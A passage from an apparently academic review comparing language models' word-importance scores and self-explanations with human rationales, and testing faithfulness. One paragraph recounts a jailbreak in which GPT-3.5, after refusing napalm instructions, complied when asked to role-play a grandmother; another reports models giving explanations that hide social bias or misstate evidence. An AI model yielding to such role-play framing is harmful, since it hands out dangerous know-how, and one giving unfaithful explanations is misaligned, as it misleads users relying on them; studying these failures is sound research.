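People agreed much better on the news articles. Their intersection-over-union of 0.73 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8 if each annotator marked between a tenth and a fifth of the words. The models' best result, 0.48, is far lower, so vague human rationales can't explain most of the gap. A model has more chances to choose the wrong passage in a long article than in a short review, because many passages in the article mention work, pay or employers but only a few show the particular sign of forced labour it has to find.

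Nor does the formula for kappa explain why agreement was lower on the long articles, because it slightly favours longer texts.

### Tokens that people don't mark

Brandl and Eberle also found that gradient-based scores often select formatting tokens. These are markers that software adds to a prompt before the language model processes it, such as one for the start of the text. The model processes them like any other tokens, so an attribution method gives them scores. An annotator sees only the article or review and would have no reason to mark them.

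In one comparison on news articles, formatting tokens made up 32% of the tokens selected by importance scores for Mistral, but only 2% of those selected by people. If the scores selected 100 tokens, including 32 formatting tokens that people had not marked, precision could be no higher than 68%, however well the method ranked the words.

Removing formatting tokens before choosing the top K would make the comparison with people fairer. The human rationale is the set of words in the article that people judged important, so it makes sense to compare it only with the scores of the article's words. The original scores might still be accurate, because a start marker can affect how the model processes everything after it. A researcher who wants to understand the model should keep the marker's score.

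Randl and colleagues note that gradient and attention methods often give punctuation high scores, and they suggest that punctuation helps a model understand the text without being evidence for the label. People can see punctuation but seldom mark it. Leaving it out of the comparison would probably raise agreement in most tasks, but in a task about grammar, a misplaced comma could be evidence for the label.

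Self-explanations mostly avoid this problem, because a model asked for important words is unlikely to list a comma or a hidden marker. This could account for part of their advantage over attribution scores. To measure how much, a researcher would need to remove formatting tokens and punctuation from both lists, match their lengths and recalculate agreement.

### Good rankings and good top choices

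The best method can also depend on whether the researcher wants a good ranking of all the words or only the top few words to be correct. *LIME-LLM* (2026) introduces a version of LIME in which a language model replaces words with fluent alternatives instead of deleting them. The paper compares it with four other methods on human rationales for film-review sentiment, hate speech and grammar.

LIME-LLM had the highest ROC-AUC on all three datasets. This statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random scores would average 0.5. On the film reviews, LIME-LLM reached 0.681, which was 34% higher than ordinary LIME and implies that LIME scored about 0.51, almost exactly chance. LLiMe, which paraphrases the text more freely, scored 0.439 on the film reviews and 0.391 on grammar, where ordinary LIME did even worse. An ROC-AUC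 below 0.5 means that the marked words tended to rank below the unmarked ones, perhaps because some marked words had negative scores.

Integrated Gradients typically had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than LIME-LLM and LLiMe, scoring 0.483 on film reviews and 0.491 on hate speech. *LIME-LLM* attributes this to gradient methods concentrating their scores on single words such as "bad". Methods that replace words with fluent text often have to change a whole phrase, which spreads importance over neighbouring words.

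The two statistics can favour different methods. For example, suppose a person marks two words in a 20-word sentence. Method A ranks one of them first and the other last, while method B ranks them fourth and fifth.

| Method | Ranks of the marked words | ROC-AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| B | 4 and 5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Method B ranks the words better overall, but its top three include none that the person marked. Method A puts one of the two marked words at the top but misses the other completely. For studies that keep only a few top words, the area under the precision-recall curve is the more relevant of these statistics.

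Some researchers use two scoring methods because a result found with both is less likely to be a quirk of one. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients and SHAP to study whether models' explanations match some groups' rationales better than others'.

The choice of cut-off can limit the measured agreement. The paper mainly uses the area under the precision-recall curve, but it also calculates intersection-over-union for the words that score at or above the median, which are about half the text. If a person marks 10% of the words, even a perfect ranking has an intersection-over-union of only about 0.2.

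In Kou's results, which model agreed more with programmers depended on the scoring method. With Input×Gradient from the writing stage, CodeParrot had the higher agreement at K = 5, with an F1 of 50.6% against InCoder's 30.7%. With first-layer attention from the reading stage, InCoder was ahead by 41.5% to 30.3%. With SHAP, the two models were within one percentage point of each other.

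## Proprietary and open-source models compared

*Think or Step-by-Step?* (2025), which introduced the ZIP score, tested two proprietary models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5, and two open-source ones, Mixtral and Llama 2. It concluded that the proprietary models agreed strongly with human judgements and that the open-source models agreed less, "particularly Llama 2".

The paper's evidence is a set of radar plots, which show values as points on spokes around a centre. One shape shows how often people chose each word of a prompt, and another shows the share of tasks on which the word was significantly important to the model. The February 2025 version gives no agreement figure for individual models, so readers have to judge by eye how well the shapes match.

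### Rebuilding the comparison for one prompt

The paper's tables list up to three significant words for each model, prompt and dataset. "Let's think step-by-step" has only three words, so its lists are complete and we can use them to rebuild the model side of the plots. The researchers used this prompt on three datasets: algebra problems (AQUA-RAT), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) and reasoning questions from the Big Bench collection. The table shows the number of datasets on which each word was significant.

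| Model | "Let's" | "think" | "step-by-step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mixtral | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Most of the gap between the two groups comes from "Let's", which was significant on two datasets for each open-source model and on none for the proprietary ones. The paper describes "Let's" as "consistently less emphasized", but this doesn't fit the tables, where it was Mixtral's highest-scoring word on both datasets with any significant words for that model. On Big Bench, though, it scored only slightly higher than "step-by-step" (58.60 against 58.50). "Step-by-step" hardly separates the two groups, since it was significant on as many datasets for GPT-4o mini as for each open-source model.

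The models' ranking also depends on whether people judged the word "think" to be important. To rank the models, we can compare each one's significant words with one person's choices, using the Jaccard index, and average over the datasets. Neither open-source model had a significant word on GSM8K, so we can either give both an index of 0 there or leave that dataset out for every model.

| The person marks | GSM8K | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 2 |
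|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "step-by-step" | included | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| "step-by-step" | left out | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "think", "step-by-step" | included | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| "think", "step-by-step" | left out | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Of the models compared, Llama 2's word-importance scores agree least with the judgement of someone who marks only "step-by-step". If the person also marks "think", the agreement is close to or higher than that of the proprietary models' scores, because Llama 2 is the only model for which both words were significant on the same dataset.

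The paper describes Llama 2 as the worst match to human choices, which gives a clue to how often people chose "think". Llama 2 and Mixtral, the two open-source models, have identical counts for "Let's" and "step-by-step". They differ only on "think", which was significant on two-thirds of the datasets for Llama 2 and on none for Mixtral. Llama 2 can therefore be further from people than Mixtral only if people chose "think" less than a third of the time. If they did, the proprietary models do agree better with people on this prompt. If they chose it more often, the tables contradict the paper's description of Llama 2. With 15 participants, a few different choices could change which of these is true.

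### "Let's", "please" and "feel free"

Similar words separate the models on other prompts. Three of the seven prompts begin with "Let's", both translation prompts begin with "Please", and one begins "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information". These openings make a request sound friendlier but add little about what to do. The researchers tested 19 combinations of prompt and dataset, and we can count how often "Let's", "please", "feel" or "free" appears in each model's top three:

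| Model | "Let's" | "please", "feel" or "free" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Mixtral | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Llama 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The two proprietary models have the lowest totals, but GPT-3.5 is closer to Mixtral than to GPT-4o mini. On the algebra problems, GPT-3.5's top word was "feel" in the "Feel free" prompt, with a ZIP score of 56, and "Let's" in a longer prompt about making a plan. So a proprietary model can also be sensitive to words that people would probably consider unimportant.

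The survey's menus offered mostly content words and left out words like "please", which may have exaggerated the difference. The paper also reports that GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 had similar mixes of parts of speech among their significant words, while Mixtral and Llama 2 had more balanced mixes. A menu weighted towards a few parts of speech will tend to favour models whose significant words are mostly those same parts of speech.

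The proprietary and open-source models overlap on translation. One prompt asks the model to translate a sentence step by step. For German, the top word was "translation" for GPT-4o mini and Mixtral, and "step-by-step" for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The four top scores were also close, from 10.92 to 13.39.

The proprietary and open-source models also had similar results on the 20 validation prompts, such as "Say the word green", where almost anyone would choose the same key word. Counting ties as successes, ZIP identified that word in 38 of 40 cases for the proprietary models and 37 of 40 for the open-source ones. The difference between the groups on "Let's think step-by-step" doesn't appear on these prompts, where one word plainly determines the output.

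### ZIP scores, accuracy and unstable answers

GPT-4o mini's ZIP scores were lower on datasets where it answered more questions correctly. These are its results with "Let's think step-by-step":

| Dataset | Accuracy | Highest ZIP score |
|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT | 68.26% | 28.44 |
| GSM8K | 91.59% | 5.83 |
| Big Bench | 96.93% | 3.80 |

*Think or Step-by-Step?* reports correlations stronger than −0.99 between ZIP scores and accuracy for all five classification prompts. The researchers take this to mean that the wording of an instruction matters more on harder tasks. However, each correlation has only three data points, one for each dataset. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers will show a correlation stronger than 0.99, positive or negative, about 9% of the time. Two of the five correlations are not significant at the 5% level. The other three are weaker evidence than they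 seem, because all five use the same datasets, and AQUA-RAT is much harder than the other two for this model.

Part of the relationship is arithmetic, because a model's answers to the original and altered prompts can differ only on questions where at least one answer is wrong. If the model gets 96.93% of answers right with both prompts, its answers can differ on at most 6.14% of questions. At 68.26% accuracy, they can differ on up to 63.48%. A word can therefore get a high ZIP score on an easy dataset only if changing it makes the model noticeably less accurate. On a hard dataset, answers can change from one wrong option to another without affecting accuracy.

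This complicates comparisons between models as well as between datasets. On Big Bench, the highest scores for "Let's think step-by-step" were 3.80 for GPT-4o mini, 48.38 for GPT-3.5, 58.60 for Mixtral and 35.13 for Llama 2. GPT-4o mini scored far below the others, while GPT-3.5 fell between the two open-source models. Any model that nearly always answers correctly, whether proprietary or open-source, has little room to respond to changes in wording.

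Randomness makes the scores even harder to compare. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.5, so the same prompt could produce different answers. ZIP's significance test takes this into account, but the score itself includes the random changes. Suppose model A changes its answer 2% of the time when the prompt stays the same and 6% of the time when one word changes. For model B, the rates are 50% and 54%. Changing the word adds four percentage points for both models, but the word's ZIP score is 6 for A and 54 for B.

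Llama 2's scores suggest this may be a serious problem. The three highest-scoring words in its prompt beginning "Take a deep breath" had ZIP scores between 80 and 82 on Big Bench. With five answer options, two independent random guesses differ 80% of the time. A score of 80 could therefore mean that changing the word left the model doing little better than guessing, or that its answers were already unstable.

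Instability in a model's answers also affects which words are statistically significant. For GPT-4o mini on Big Bench, "problem" was significant in one prompt with a score of only 1.95, presumably because the model almost always repeated its answer when the prompt was unchanged. Mixtral had no significant words for "Let's think step-by-step" on GSM8K, although words in other prompts scored above 30 on the same dataset. If its answers to the original prompt varied a lot, even a word with a real effect could have failed the significance test. The radar plots count these significant words, so they compare models with very different thresholds for significance.

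### GPT-4 and five code models

Kou and colleagues found almost the opposite of the ZIP study. When they scored words by replacing each with BERT's prediction, GPT-4 agreed with programmers less than any of the five open-source models did. With SHAP, it was level with them or very slightly ahead:

| Method and model | F1, K = 5 | Alpha, K = 5 | F1, K = 10 | Alpha, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT replacement, GPT-4 | 30.0% | 0.04 | 46.0% | 0.17 |
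| BERT replacement, open-source models | 44.3–47.1% | 0.25–0.29 | 50.8–52.3% | 0.25–0.28 |
| SHAP, GPT-4 | 31.7% | 0.12 | 42.9% | 0.20 |
| SHAP, open-source models | 30.0–31.4% | 0.10–0.12 | 40.9–42.0% | 0.17–0.19 |

At K = 20, GPT-4 was close to the other models with both methods, but by then the lists included most words in many descriptions.

The SHAP result is weak evidence that the models are alike, because scores that are mostly noise would give every model about the same result. SHAP's rankings were little better than random for the open-source models, and GPT-4's precision also varied little across the three values of K (34.7%, 34.2% and 33.1%).

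Kou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's low agreement under BERT replacement may come from a reasoning strategy unlike a programmer's. They base this on GPT-4's alpha of 0.04, which is close to chance, compared with 0.25 or above for the open-source models. But GPT-4's ranking of words is odd, because its precision rose from 32.7% at K = 5 to 36.7% at K = 10, while every open-source model's fell. If nearly all the descriptions had at least ten tokens, about 41% of the tokens that GPT-4 ranked sixth to tenth matched the programmers' choices, compared with 33% of its top five. For CodeGen, the figures are about 32% and 52%.

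GPT-4's result may also come from the scoring method, which uses BLEU to compare the text of two programs and doesn't check what they do. A capable model can write the same function in many ways, with different variable names or a loop in place of a built-in command. If replacing "the" leads to such a rewrite, "the" gets a high score even though both programs work identically. To test this explanation, a researcher could run GPT-4 several times on the unchanged description and see how much the programs differ. Scoring each replacement by whether the program still passes its tests would also help, because changes in style would no longer count.

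Of the models in this study, GPT-4 agreed least with people about which words matter, but it was the best programmer. It solved 67% of the tasks at the first attempt, while the best open-source model, CodeGen, solved 23.7%. Kou and colleagues cite a reported size of about 1.76 trillion parameters for GPT-4, roughly 290 times that of GPT-J, the largest of the others.

Among the open-source models, though, programming ability seems to make little difference to agreement. CodeParrot, the weakest at programming, had the same alpha as CodeGen with BERT replacement at K = 5, although this may reflect BERT's predictions more than either model's behaviour.

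### GPT-4 Turbo leads, but GPT-3.5 does not

Fayyaz and colleagues asked two proprietary and three open-source models to list the words that were evidence for a label, and compared their answers. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, when the models had to list the same number of words as people had marked. Each score is for whichever of the study's two prompts worked better for that model.

| Model | e-SNLI | MedicalBios |
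|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 55.78 | 59.28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.31 | 57.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.93 | 52.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.65 | 58.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.97 | 48.43 |

GPT-4 Turbo came first on both datasets, but GPT-3.5 Turbo came last on e-SNLI and third on MedicalBios. The two proprietary models differed by 11.5 points on e-SNLI, more than the 6.3 points between the best and worst open-source models. Knowing that a model is proprietary would therefore do little to help us predict its agreement with people.

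GPT-4 Turbo led by only 0.43 points on MedicalBios, which has 100 biographies. If F1 typically varies by 30 points from one text to another, the margin of error for each average is about six points. GPT-4 Turbo's 4.85-point lead on e-SNLI is more convincing because the test set has 300 sentence pairs. Three of the four other models were much further behind than Llama 2 on e-SNLI.

The size of the lead also depends on how many words the models list. The table below shows each proprietary model's score minus the best open-source score, again using the better prompt for each model.

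| Number of words | GPT-4 Turbo, e-SNLI | GPT-4 Turbo, MedicalBios | GPT-3.5 Turbo, e-SNLI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own choice | +1.8 | +2.2 | −1.5 | −6.0 |
| Fixed share of the text | +1.4 | +0.2 | −8.0 | −3.9 |
| Same number as people | +4.9 | +0.4 | −6.6 | −1.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo is ahead in all six comparisons, and its ranking is fairly robust, though some of its leads are too small to matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo is behind in all six, so the results don't show a general advantage for proprietary models.

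After fine-tuning, all three open-source models classified the examples more accurately than GPT-4 Turbo on both datasets, but Llama 2's best self-explanation score on e-SNLI was 50.58, still about five points below GPT-4 Turbo's. Better classification alone therefore doesn't explain GPT-4 Turbo's higher agreement with human judgements on these sentence pairs. The self-explanation prompt already supplied the correct label, so the models only had to recognise which words supported it and follow an instruction about how many to list. GPT-4 Turbo may be better at both.

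These results don't directly contradict the ZIP study, because Fayyaz and colleagues asked models to list evidence in a text, while the ZIP researchers altered instructions and observed the effect. GPT-3.5 might respond to the instruction words that people consider important and still be mediocre at listing evidence. But then the claim about proprietary models would apply only to instructions, where its numerical support is weakest.

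### What else separates the two groups

All the proprietary models in the three studies come from OpenAI, so anything they have in common could result from how that company trains its models. *Think or Step-by-Step?* attributes the similarity between GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 to their related architectures. If that is right, a proprietary model from Google or Anthropic might give quite different results.

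The studies also include too few models. If agreement had nothing to do with ownership, both proprietary models in the ZIP study would still rank above both open-source ones one time in six by chance. With only four models, no result could be statistically significant evidence of a difference between the two groups, however many questions the researchers asked each model. In Kou's study, the single proprietary model would also come last out of six by chance one time in six.

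The models also differ in age. GPT-4o mini came out about a year after Llama 2, and GPT-4 is newer than all five of the code models that Kou and colleagues compared it with. Developers improved their methods quickly in those years, particularly for training models to follow instructions, so a newer open-source model might be affected as little by "Let's" as GPT-4o mini was. Fayyaz's results suggest that newer models don't always agree more with people, since Llama 3 agreed with them more than Llama 2 did on biographies but less on sentence pairs.

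In the ZIP study, OpenAI's GPT-4 was also used to make the measurements, by writing the synonyms and co-hyponyms that replaced each word. Filters then removed alterations with a semantic similarity of 30% or less to the original, and those that a language model judged meaningless or ungrammatical. For instance, they kept "Let's think bit-by-bit" but removed "Let's think piecemeal".

GPT-4's replacements may be less unusual for other OpenAI models, which probably learned from similar data. If so, replacing "Let's" with a synonym could leave GPT-4o mini's answers unchanged but alter Llama 2's, and the word would seem important only for Llama 2. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. The paper's tables combine all the alterations into one score, so they can't show whether removing "Let's", which needs no synonym, affected the open-source models more than the proprietary ones.

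Because of the grammar filter, the researchers may also have tested some words more thoroughly than others. They kept the version of "Let's think step-by-step" without "step-by-step" because it is still grammatical, but discarded the version of "to be sure we have the right answer" without "sure" because it is not. The score for "sure" therefore depends only on replacements, which makes it more reliant on GPT-4's choice of words.

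The newest models in these comparisons date from 2024. Brandl and Eberle tested some later ones, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, but those are open-source too, so their results can't show whether proprietary models of the same generation agree more with people. The three studies cover a few models from a period when GPT-4 was well ahead of any model with downloadable weights, so we can't use them to judge how current models compare.

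### A comparison that would isolate openness

Publishing a model's weights does not change how the model behaves when run in the same way, so openness can't by itself affect agreement with human judgements. Any lasting difference between proprietary and open-source models must come from something that tends to go with ownership, such as the data that companies use for the models they sell, or hidden instructions that a service adds to each prompt.

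A good test would therefore start with pairs of models that have similar accuracy on the chosen task and similar release dates. Some pairs should come from a single company. Google, for example, sells access to Gemini and publishes the weights of Gemma, so comparing them would hold constant at least part of the company's data and methods. The test should also include several companies. With four independent models on each side, the chance of all the proprietary models outranking all the open-source ones by luck would be one in 70, compared with one in six for the ZIP study. Models from the same company aren't fully independent, so the test should use more than four on each side.

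Researchers comparing proprietary and open-source models would have to score every model with the same method, one that works without access to weights. Open-source models can also supply gradients and attention weights, but if researchers used those for one group and perturbation for the other, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the method or from whether the models were proprietary. Fayyaz's attribution scores for Llama and Mistral, for instance, can't be compared with GPT-4 Turbo's self-explanations. Human writers could prepare the altered prompts for perturbation, or several unrelated language models could each write a share of them. Every model would receive the same altered prompts in either case.

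Each model would also answer the original prompt many times. The researchers could then subtract the rate at which those answers disagree from the rate after a word changes, which would remove most of the advantage that stable models have in the ZIP scores. In the earlier example, the word would score 4 for both models. The researchers should also report changes from right to wrong separately from changes between two wrong answers, because only changes from right to wrong show that the word helped.

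One group of participants could judge the prompts once, choosing from every word rather than from a list of nouns and verbs. The researchers would then take each model's highest-scoring words, matching the number people had chosen, and correct the overlap for chance.

Ability could still differ slightly within a pair, so it would help to include small and large versions of the same open-source models. If agreement rises with size within a family, the researchers can estimate how much of the gap between a proprietary model and its partner comes from ability. They could also run one open-source model twice, once directly and once behind a typical hidden system prompt, to see how much the service affects the scores. If the gap within pairs is no larger than the usual difference between two proprietary models of equal accuracy, ownership does not usefully predict agreement.

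## Whether high agreement shows that the model uses those words

Suppose a study finds that a model's highest-scoring words closely match the words people chose. It is tempting to conclude that the model works from the right evidence. The full argument is:

1. People pick the words that matter to the task.
2. The importance scores show which words the model used.
3. The two sets of words overlap more than they would by chance.
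4. Therefore, the model relies on the right words.

A study of agreement tests only the overlap. Researchers need separate evidence that people chose well and that the scores are faithful.

### Whether people pick the right words

A human rationale shows what people think a model should use, but a successful model may use something else. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* against using human labels to judge faithfulness. They add that an explanation method has to work on a model's mistakes as well as on its correct answers. If a model wrongly decides that "There are ten children playing" follows from the sentence about five children, the words in the human rationale, "Five" and "ten", are evidence against its answer. A faithful explanation of the mistake might list "children" and "playing" instead, so it would get a low agreement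 score.

People's choices are easiest to defend when the task can't be done without the words they marked. In the programming task about two numbers and a threshold, "closer" is such a word. A model that writes the correct function must have used it, unless the model had memorised the program or could guess the word from the rest of the description. Agreement with programmers is therefore better evidence that the model uses the words they marked when it also solves the task.

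### Whether the scores show what the model used

Fayyaz and colleagues provide a counterexample for self-explanations. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2's word lists for the e-SNLI sentence pairs reached an F1 of 50.93, against about 27 for random words. But when the researchers masked every word of both sentences, only 0.34% of Llama 2's predictions changed. If its answers hardly depended on the sentences, they can't have depended much on the words it listed.

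In the agreement test, Llama 2 was given the true label to explain, but in the masking test it explained the label it had predicted. When it labelled a contradictory pair "entailment", its word lists from the two tests may have had little in common, so the F1 of 50.93 doesn't measure how well the masked lists agreed with human judgements. The counterexample still holds, because masking the whole input masks every word the model could have listed.

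A flip rate misses changes in confidence that leave the label the same, so the sentences may have had some effect on Llama 2's probabilities. But the model gave the same label to almost every pair. When the researchers masked the instruction as well as the sentences, flip rates rose to as much as 100%, which suggests that the answers depended mainly on the instruction.

Comparing several models before fine-tuning shows how little agreement reveals about reliance on the text:

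| Model and dataset | Best F1 with people | Predictions flipped by masking the whole input |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, e-SNLI | 50.93 | 0.34% |
| Llama 2, MedicalBios | 52.23 | 60.00% |
| Mistral, e-SNLI | 46.97 | 2.33% |
| Mistral, MedicalBios | 48.43 | 97.73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, e-SNLI | 44.31 | 89.00% |

Llama 2 agreed with people about equally well on both datasets, but its answers depended on the text for only one of them, the biographies. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest agreement in the table, yet its answers depended heavily on the sentences.

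A defender of the argument could reply that self-explanations are the weakest kind of score. Perturbation scores come from changes in the output, so if removing "superb" lowers a model's confidence, the answer did depend on "superb", at least while the other words stayed in place. This is a good reply, but then the perturbation is what shows that the model relies on the word, and agreement shows only that people also think the word matters.

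Perturbation scores would probably have revealed Llama 2's problem, because removing any one word would almost never have changed its label. A researcher who kept only the top K words could still have missed it, since there are always K words in that list, even if all the scores are close to zero.

### Whether the overlap is more than chance

Random words are a weak baseline, because people mostly mark content words. Suppose a text has 20 words, eight of them content words, and a person marks four of the eight. Four words picked at random from the whole text would have an average F1 of 0.20. Four picked at random from the content words would average 0.50, which is far above chance even though this method uses no information from the model.

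Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that exploits this preference. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show which words the model had used.

A stricter baseline would be a list made without the model under study, such as the words that a different language model picks from the text. If the importance scores agree with people no better than this list does, their agreement isn't evidence that the model relies on those words, although it may. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* proposes a similar test for language models' accounts of human decisions, which is to check whether a system that merely produces plausible reasons would pass the same evaluation.

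### Using the right words in the wrong way

Even if all three premises are true, the model may misuse the words it relies on. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. After the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30 replies.

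A programmer could reasonably mark "max" and "min" as important, and a perturbation method would give them high scores. The programmer and the method would agree perfectly about which words mattered, even though the model used the names as a description of the range and did not use the arithmetic. To detect this, a researcher has to check how the output changes and whether it becomes more or less accurate.

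### Flip rates after fine-tuning

After fine-tuning, the three open-source models no longer ignored the sentences, and Fayyaz and colleagues repeated the masking test on them. These are the flip rates on e-SNLI, in per cent. In every row but the last, each method could mask no more words than people had marked.

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 32.67 | 45.00 | 36.67 |
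| Self-explanation, long prompt | 37.00 | 50.33 | 47.00 |
| Self-explanation, short prompt | 40.33 | 55.00 | 50.67 |
| Attention | 48.00 | 61.00 | 48.67 |
| Saliency | 52.67 | 54.67 | 55.00 |
| Input×Gradient | 45.33 | 53.33 | 56.00 |
| Human rationale | 49.67 | 60.00 | 62.00 |
| Every word | 66.33 | 63.00 | 77.33 |

Masking the words in human rationales flipped 50% to 62% of predictions, while masking random words flipped 33% to 45%. The words people picked therefore tended to matter to the trained models, which supports the argument's first premise for this task.

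The self-explanations did worse than the human rationales. With the short prompt, their advantage over random words was between 45% and 67% of the human rationales' advantage. The gap for Llama 2 is only five points, which could be chance in a test of 300 pairs. But the self-explanations also did worse for both other models, with both prompts, and on MedicalBios. This may be partly because models sometimes listed too few words or words that weren't in the text, which would leave less to mask.

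For Llama 2 after fine-tuning, the method that agreed best with people was also the least faithful, as measured by flip rate. Long-prompt self-explanations had higher agreement than short-prompt self-explanations, saliency and Input×Gradient, but the lowest flip rate of the four.

Flip rates are also an imperfect measure of which words a model uses. When Llama 2 could list any number of words, masking the words in its long-prompt self-explanations flipped 67% of predictions, more than masking every word did. This can happen because a model still gives an answer when the whole text is blank, and that answer sometimes matches its original one. The high flip rate for random words shows that masking also disrupts the model regardless of which words it removes.

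A low flip rate doesn't prove that the model ignored the masked words either. On MedicalBios, masking human rationales flipped only 21% to 25% of predictions, while masking the whole biography flipped 74% to 84%. The unmarked parts of a biography often contain enough clues to identify the specialty.

### Faithfulness curves

Brandl and Eberle reached a more favourable conclusion, that self-explanations are at least as faithful as human rationales. They masked words from film reviews and news articles a few at a time and measured the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and the alternative. They treated an explanation as more faithful if its faithfulness curve, which plots this gap against the share of the text masked, fell earlier and more steeply. The curve fell most steeply for self-explanations, especially as the first 5% to 10% of the text was masked.

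The order of masking helps explain why the two studies differ. Brandl and Eberle searched each rationale for the tokens whose removal lowered the gap most and masked those first, one token at a time for the reviews and three at a time for the articles. The start of the curve therefore shows the effect of the few most influential tokens in a rationale. When they masked the self-explanations in random order, the gap fell less sharply.

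Fayyaz and colleagues masked all the words in each list at once, which can favour a different explanation from masking only the best word in each. Suppose a self-explanation contains one word that lowers the gap by 30 points when masked and four words that have no effect, while a human rationale contains five words that each lower it by 15. The self-explanation does better if only the best word is masked, by 30 points to 15, but if the effects add up, the human rationale does better when the whole list is masked, by 75 points to 30.

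The studies also tested different predictions. Brandl and Eberle used only texts that the models had classified correctly, and the models classified nearly all the English film reviews correctly without fine-tuning. A model that gives every text the same label would have had less influence on their results. Their curves also show drops in confidence that wouldn't change a label.

The studies disagree more directly about attribution scores. Fayyaz and colleagues found that these were generally more faithful than self-explanations, while Brandl and Eberle found them less faithful for the first few tokens. But Brandl and Eberle masked tokens in attribution-score order, without the search they used for the other rationales. That search chooses tokens by the same effect that the curve then measures, so it gives self-explanations a considerable advantage. The comparison between self-explanations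 and human rationales is fairer because they used the search for both, although a longer list would still give the search more tokens to choose from.

On some news articles, the gap fell and then partly recovered as the researchers masked more words. They suggest that removing an influential phrase can change the meaning of the remaining evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that masking tests assume each part of a text contributes independently. That assumption seems to fail on these articles. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness tests as proxies that rely on different assumptions, so their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

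Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular task, model or group of inputs, because researchers can nearly always find a case where a method fails. The evidence from Llama 2 fits that approach, since its self-explanations were useless for explaining its e-SNLI answers before fine-tuning but moderately informative afterwards.

### The dispute over plausibility

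Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people shouldn't judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation wouldn't need one. Human approval can therefore only measure plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They suggest that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would believe it.

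Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, describe a similar case in medicine. A hypothetical model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation lists the white blood cell count and serotonin level, but the prediction depends on the day of the week of the appointment. A doctor would probably accept the false explanation, and needs to see the true one because it would look absurd.

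They also give a real example, in which GPT-3.5 refused a request for instructions for making napalm and listed "produce" and "napalm" as the important words. When the user asked it to play a dead grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory, it complied. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the refusal wasn't really a response to the word "napalm". This doesn't quite follow, since the word could have caused the refusal and the story could then have overridden its effect. Replacing "napalm" with something harmless in the original request would be a better test.

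In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) found more systematic evidence that plausible explanations can mislead. They used a language model to change particular concepts in a question and estimated how much each concept affected the answer. When they compared these effects with the models' explanations, they found that some explanations hid the influence of social bias. On medical questions, some explanations misstated which evidence had influenced the answer.

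A plausible explanation can meet a reader's needs even when it isn't faithful. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a student who asks for the value of 5! wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. If the model had simply memorised the answer, a faithful explanation would teach the student nothing about factorials. The same plausible explanation could mislead a doctor who is deciding whether to trust a prediction, because the doctor needs an explanation that is faithful as well as understandable. Plausibility and faithfulness are therefore both worth measuring, but separately.

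A more ambitious defence is that more plausible explanations also tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness on e-SNLI and on ComVE, a test of common sense. GPT-4o rated the plausibility of explanations that models wrote in ordinary sentences, and the researchers measured faithfulness by altering values inside the models. The paper warns that the sample was small. Larger models also wrote better explanations, so the correlation may reflect differences in general ability. It doesn't establish that the more plausible of two explanations from the same model is more faithful, and Llama 2's results after fine-tuning are a counterexample.

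### How readers perceive highlighted words

People may misread an explanation even when its scores are accurate. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with the words coloured in different shades of red. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought a given word had been to a model. The colours were random, so a word's length or meaning should have made no difference to its rating.

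Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, but they also rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. People also rated words with strongly positive or negative meanings higher than their colours justified, which suggests that they partly reported what they would have found important themselves. One participant gave a full stop a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they couldn't see why it would matter.

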